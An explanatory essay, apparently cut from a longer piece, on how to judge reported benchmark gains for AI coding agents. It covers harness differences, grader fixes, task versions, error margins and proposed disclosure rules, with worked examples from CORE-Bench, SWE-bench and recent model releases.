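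A gain from a native harness can also mean that the alternative suits the model badly. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Kimi's average score was 0.055 higher in its native harness than in Claude Code. But its score in OpenCode, which isn't designed for any particular model, was also 0.046 higher than in Claude Code, so most of the difference seems to come from a poor fit with Claude Code.

Training a model narrowly on one harness could still give it a real advantage in that harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on transcripts from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the original models varied far less. Evaluators who test such a model only in a common harness will underestimate how well it works for its developer's customers. If they test it only in its native harness, they will overestimate how well it works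 elsewhere.

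## Reading a reported gain

Most people see these comparisons as a single sentence in an announcement, such as "the new model scores 8 points higher". A reader can ask six questions to decide how much of that claim to believe. The order of the questions matters, because calculating the error on a difference between two scores is useless if the scores come from different tests.

| Question | What still follows if nobody gives the answer |
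| --- | --- |
| 1. Did both agents do the same tasks, from the same version of the benchmark? | Each agent got its score on its own tasks, and the 8 points may mean nothing |
| 2. Did they run in the same version of the same harness? | The new model-harness pair beat the old pair |
| 3. Did they have the same budget and number of attempts? | The new agent did better, perhaps because it had more to spend |
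| 4. Did the same grader mark both? | The new agent got more marks, perhaps for work of the same quality |
| 5. How large is the error? | The new agent did better on that occasion, perhaps by luck |
| 6. Who tuned the harness or the prompts, and on which tasks? | The gain holds on the tasks tested and may shrink on new ones |

Two scores reported for the same benchmark may come from different tasks. According to Morph, Scale AI, which runs the SWE-bench Pro leaderboards, released a second version of the benchmark with 642 checked tasks in September 2026. But the difference in tasks is sometimes too small to matter. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its machines. This changes GPT-5 mini's score on another leaderboard by only 0.1 points, and it can change a score by 3.2 points at most, so it couldn't account for all of an 8-point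 gain.

Changing the grader can also move every score at once. Snorkel AI (2026), a data company, replaced the single model judge in its Senior SWE-Bench with a panel of two, and scores fell by around 4% on average. A new model graded by the panel would look worse than an equally good model graded by the old judge.

If an announcement omits the margin of error, readers can estimate it from the number of tasks. When scores are near 50%, an 8-point gain could easily be luck on 100 tasks but is unlikely to be luck on 500.

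### How Claude Opus 4.5 gained 53 points

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% with no change to the model. Anthropic's guide attributes the rise to grading fixes and a less constrained harness together, and gives only the first and last scores. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team, gives the intermediate score. Moving the model from the leaderboard's own harness, CORE-Agent, to Claude Code raised its score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading then raised it to 95%.

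The team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval. This was reasonable, but it caused grading faults when all three runs gave exactly the same number, because the interval then left no room for tiny rounding differences. Some tasks also had instructions with more than one valid reading. The team marked Opus's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

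These figures split the gain in only one order, harness first and then grading, because the team didn't publish a corrected score for CORE-Agent, but its range can be calculated. In CORE-Agent, Opus passed 19 of the original 45 tasks. Its corrected score would be 19 out of 44 (43%) if the grading faults caused none of its failures, and 27 out of 44 (61%) if they caused failures on all eight affected tasks. Claude Code's corrected score is 42 out of 44 (95%). Assuming the grader made no other mistakes on CORE-Agent's answers, the harness therefore accounts for 34 to 52 of the 53 points and the grading for 1 to 19, so the harness mattered more in either case.

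Extra spending doesn't explain the 36-point harness gain, because the higher-scoring run cost less. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists \$87 for the run in Claude Code and \$169 for the one in CORE-Agent, before any discount for repeated text. Each score comes from a single run, but the gain is too large to be luck, since its standard error is only about 10 points.

The leaderboard gives a hand-corrected score, 95.5%, only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 62.2% in the same harness is uncorrected, so the gap between the two scores reflects a difference in grading as well as in models. The fair comparison uses Opus's uncorrected score of 77.8%.

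Whether Opus 4.5 improved on its predecessor also depends on the harness. On the same tasks with the same automatic grader, it scored 9 points lower than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent and 36 points higher in Claude Code. Anthropic could truthfully have announced either result. The 9-point deficit may be luck, since it amounts to only four tasks and Opus 4.1 scored no higher than 42% when set to high reasoning effort, but the 36-point lead isn't luck. The leaderboard's team doesn't know what caused the lead. The newer model may be better tuned to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold back models that no longer need them.

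### Nine points from a harness defect

A gain can mislead even when both models do the same tasks in the same harness with the same grader. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra of Anthropic tested two models as data analysts that write database queries. The newer model scored nine points higher, which seemed worth reporting to Anthropic's researchers.

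Before sending the result, Buleandra read the transcripts. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a query returns, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the nine-point gain disappeared. Arize doesn't describe the defect, but a harness that mishandled long results would be consistent with this account.

The nine-point difference was a correct measurement of the two model-harness pairs. A company that deployed both models in the defective harness would have seen about the same difference. But it came largely from an interaction between model and harness, and Buleandra had nearly reported it as a gain in the model.

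None of the six questions would have exposed this. An evaluator can find it by listing the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed, then reading both transcripts for each. If both agents score near 50% and their results correlate at 0.5, a test of 100 tasks would have about 25 such tasks, and one person can read their transcripts in a few days. Readers outside the company can do this only if it publishes the transcripts.

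### Epoch AI's upgrade

Epoch AI released all three changes in its February 2026 upgrade of SWE-bench Verified together, as version 2.0.0. Scores rose, so a reader can conclude that the old set-up had been lowering them. But the log doesn't give before-and-after scores for any model, so a reader can't tell how much it lowered them or which change helped most.

*Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, a 2026 gu-log blog post, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's harness and 76.3% according to OpenAI, and attributes the gap to the harness. The two figures don't isolate the harness's effect, because OpenAI may have used different tasks, a different budget or more attempts. They also don't show how Epoch's own scores changed, because they come from two different organisations' tests.

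The rest of Epoch's log is a good model for other evaluators. Epoch states whether it expects each later change to affect existing scores. The day after the upgrade, for example, it fixed a bug in how it counted the reasoning tokens of Google's models, and said the bug hadn't affected any model already evaluated. Readers can therefore compare a score from version 2.0.0 with one from 2.0.3, but not with one from before the upgrade. Epoch also publishes its limits of 2 million new tokens and 20 million cached ones per task. It has seen models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop, so they are unlikely to affect a comparison.

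### Reading a model release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. They share the same weights, but Fable has safeguards that hand some requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. R&D World (2026) and Agentpedia list these scores from Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's tests:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Gain that belongs to the model |
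| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.0% | 80.3% | Probably most of it, as a test score |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% | 95.0% | 95.5% | Unclear |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.7% | 84.3% | 88.0% | Perhaps some of Mythos's 5.3 points |
| OSWorld-Verified | 83.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% | None established |

According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic averaged its scores over five trials at maximum effort. The card also has updated figures for Opus 4.8, so Anthropic seems to have accounted for at least some harness changes since that model's release. R&D World warns that harness changes still affect comparisons with Opus 4.8 and comparisons on OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer.

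The gain on SWE-bench Pro is the strongest of the four. At nearly 11 points, it is several times the expected error on 731 tasks. It also holds up after controlling for cost, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, so higher spending alone doesn't explain it. But it may not mean that Fable fixes 11 points more real bugs. To reach 80%, Fable must have passed many of the tasks that OpenAI's audit found broken, while Opus 4.8 could have reached its score by passing few or none of them.

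On SWE-bench Verified, the same problem affects the whole gain. OpenAI's earlier audit suggested that a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%, and both models are already past that. The 6.4-point gain is in a range where passing often depends on details that the task descriptions leave out. A model might get more of these details right because it is better at programming or because it saw more of the answers in training.

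On Terminal-Bench, Fable's safeguards interrupted 20.9% of its trials, and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Fable's 1.6-point lead is therefore the gain a customer would get, while Mythos's 5.3-point lead is closer to the gain from the model. If the interruptions account for the whole gap between Fable and Mythos, they lowered success on the affected trials by about 18 points. Even the 5.3-point lead is uncertain, because with 89 tasks the standard error for single trials compared task by task is nearly 4 points, and averaging five trials reduces it only somewhat.

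Comparisons with other companies' models are weaker still, because Anthropic copied those scores from the companies' own publications. GPT-5.5's 83.4% on Terminal-Bench comes from OpenAI's tests in Codex, while Agentpedia reports that Anthropic used a mini-SWE-agent harness. Because the harnesses differ, these figures don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 is the better model for command-line work.

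On OSWorld, Fable and Mythos gained 1.6 points over Opus 4.8, and a preview version of Mythos had already scored 85.4%. The harness also changed, so the scores show no clear progress.

Effort settings are also worth checking. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic corrected it to state that Fable did best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not at maximum. Comparing a new model at its best setting with an old one at maximum would not treat the two equally.

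Newer releases raise the same difficulties. When Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September 2026, Morph listed it at 89.9% on SWE-bench Pro, 9.9 points above Fable 5. Both scores came from the models' developers, and Scale's standardized leaderboards had not changed since July. On a Snorkel AI benchmark of code quality, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 16.33% of the checkpoints and GPT-5.6 Sol 14.29%, a difference of four checkpoints out of 196. GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse on the benchmark's two looser measures. It also ran in Codex 0.153.3, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex 0.145.0, so even if the gain is real, it can't be credited to the model alone.

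### Comparing models over several years

The problem grows with time, because developers improve their harnesses along with their models and eventually withdraw the old models. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* collects nine scores that Anthropic reported on SWE-bench Verified up to February 2026. Anthropic stopped using a custom harness partway through that series. The last increase, 0.52 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, came with a change to the prompt. The prompt change could explain an increase that small, but a prompt change could not explain the whole rise to four in five.

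Using the same harness for every model avoids this. SWE-bench's own leaderboard did so in its February 2026 run (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*), and CAIS compared models back to GPT-4o in a single set-up. This method leaves out any gains from better harnesses. It can also underrate newer models if the harness suits them less and less. On CORE-Bench, an evaluator who used only CORE-Agent would have reported that Anthropic's best model got worse between August and November 2025.

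Rerunning the old models in the newest harness has the opposite bias. Developers build a new harness around the models they have at the time, and older models may perform poorly in it. Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, so comparing it with Opus 4.5 only in Claude Code exaggerates how much Opus 4.5 improved on what people could already do. The method also stops working once a company withdraws the old model.

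If no harness can run every model, an evaluator can link two harnesses through a model that ran in both. The evaluator measures earlier model gains in the old harness and later ones in the new, and counts the linking model's change in score as the harness's gain. The model and harness gains always add up to the total, but the size of each depends on the linking model, as the CORE-Bench results show. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 15 of the 45 tasks in CORE-Agent, and Opus 4.5 solved 35 in Claude Code, a total gain of 20.

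| Linking model | Tasks credited to better models | Tasks credited to the harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 24 | −4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 | 16 |

Each of these is a correct calculation from the published scores. Some of the variation is luck, since every agent ran only once, but four tasks and 24 tasks are very different estimates of how much the models improved. An evaluator who changes harness should therefore run several models in both the old and new versions while those models are still available, and report the range of estimates.

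The tests change as well. Zhu and colleagues cite a re-examination of BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, that found many of the original answers had changed or become inaccessible, which makes later agents look worse. Grading faults can also make later agents look worse by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form. When CORE-Bench was new, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to give such answers. Exposure to the answers in training, by contrast, makes newer models look better. If evaluators save each agent's finished work, they can mark it again with a corrected grader, but measuring the harness's effect still requires running the model again.

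### What a report should disclose

In *CORE-Bench is solved*, the leaderboard's team complains that most published model results don't identify the harness, and asks AI companies to identify it. Two papers have proposed fuller reporting rules.

Zhang and colleagues want every result to come with a "Harness Card". The card has seven groups of fields, covering details including time and step limits, the tools and their error messages, how the harness shortens the history, when it retries, and what it checks before submitting. To compare models, an evaluator must either run them all in one named harness or test at least two models in two harnesses and report the interaction. Developers can still use any harness, and readers have to work out which differences matter.

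Zhu and colleagues propose that everyone compare models in one standard harness, which would spare readers that work. The standard would have numbered versions, every score would be reported with its version number, and nobody would compare scores across versions. MLPerf, a benchmark for computer hardware, already works this way. Companies could still design products as they wished, since the standard would apply only to tests of models.

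CORE-Bench shows a problem with this plan. Zhu and colleagues recommend basing the standard harness on a software library called smolagents, which CORE-Agent is also built on. Such a standard would have scored Opus 4.5 at 42%, although the model could reach 78% in a different harness. Version numbers would have kept the records clear but would not have revealed this gap. A standard harness gives a usable common score, but someone still has to run the models in other harnesses to find out what it misses.

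The Harness Card has no field for how many harnesses the developer tried or which tasks it used to choose between them. A developer could test 60 harnesses, pick the one that scored highest by luck, and still fill in every field correctly. Zhang and colleagues accept that disclosure alone may not stop developers from choosing a harness to make their model look good.

Anyone reporting a gain should at least answer the six questions for both the old and new agents. They should also give each agent's result on every task, so that others can compare the agents and look for the tasks that account for the gain.

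Companies can report a harness's version number, its token limit, the number of attempts and a description of the tuning while revealing very little about its design. Other fields on Zhang and colleagues' card, such as hidden tools and the rules for shortening the history, would expose the design. Companies may object that this is a trade secret, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers have strong reasons to compete on it. A company that withholds those fields can publish a second score for each model in a public harness. Readers can then use the public score to compare models and the score from the company's own harness to compare products.

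Expense is a weak excuse, at least for ordinary coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks for about \$216 in total. Secrecy doesn't prevent independent checks either, as long as outsiders can use the product. After an Anthropic researcher reported the Claude Code result on CORE-Bench, the leaderboard's team validated it in three days.
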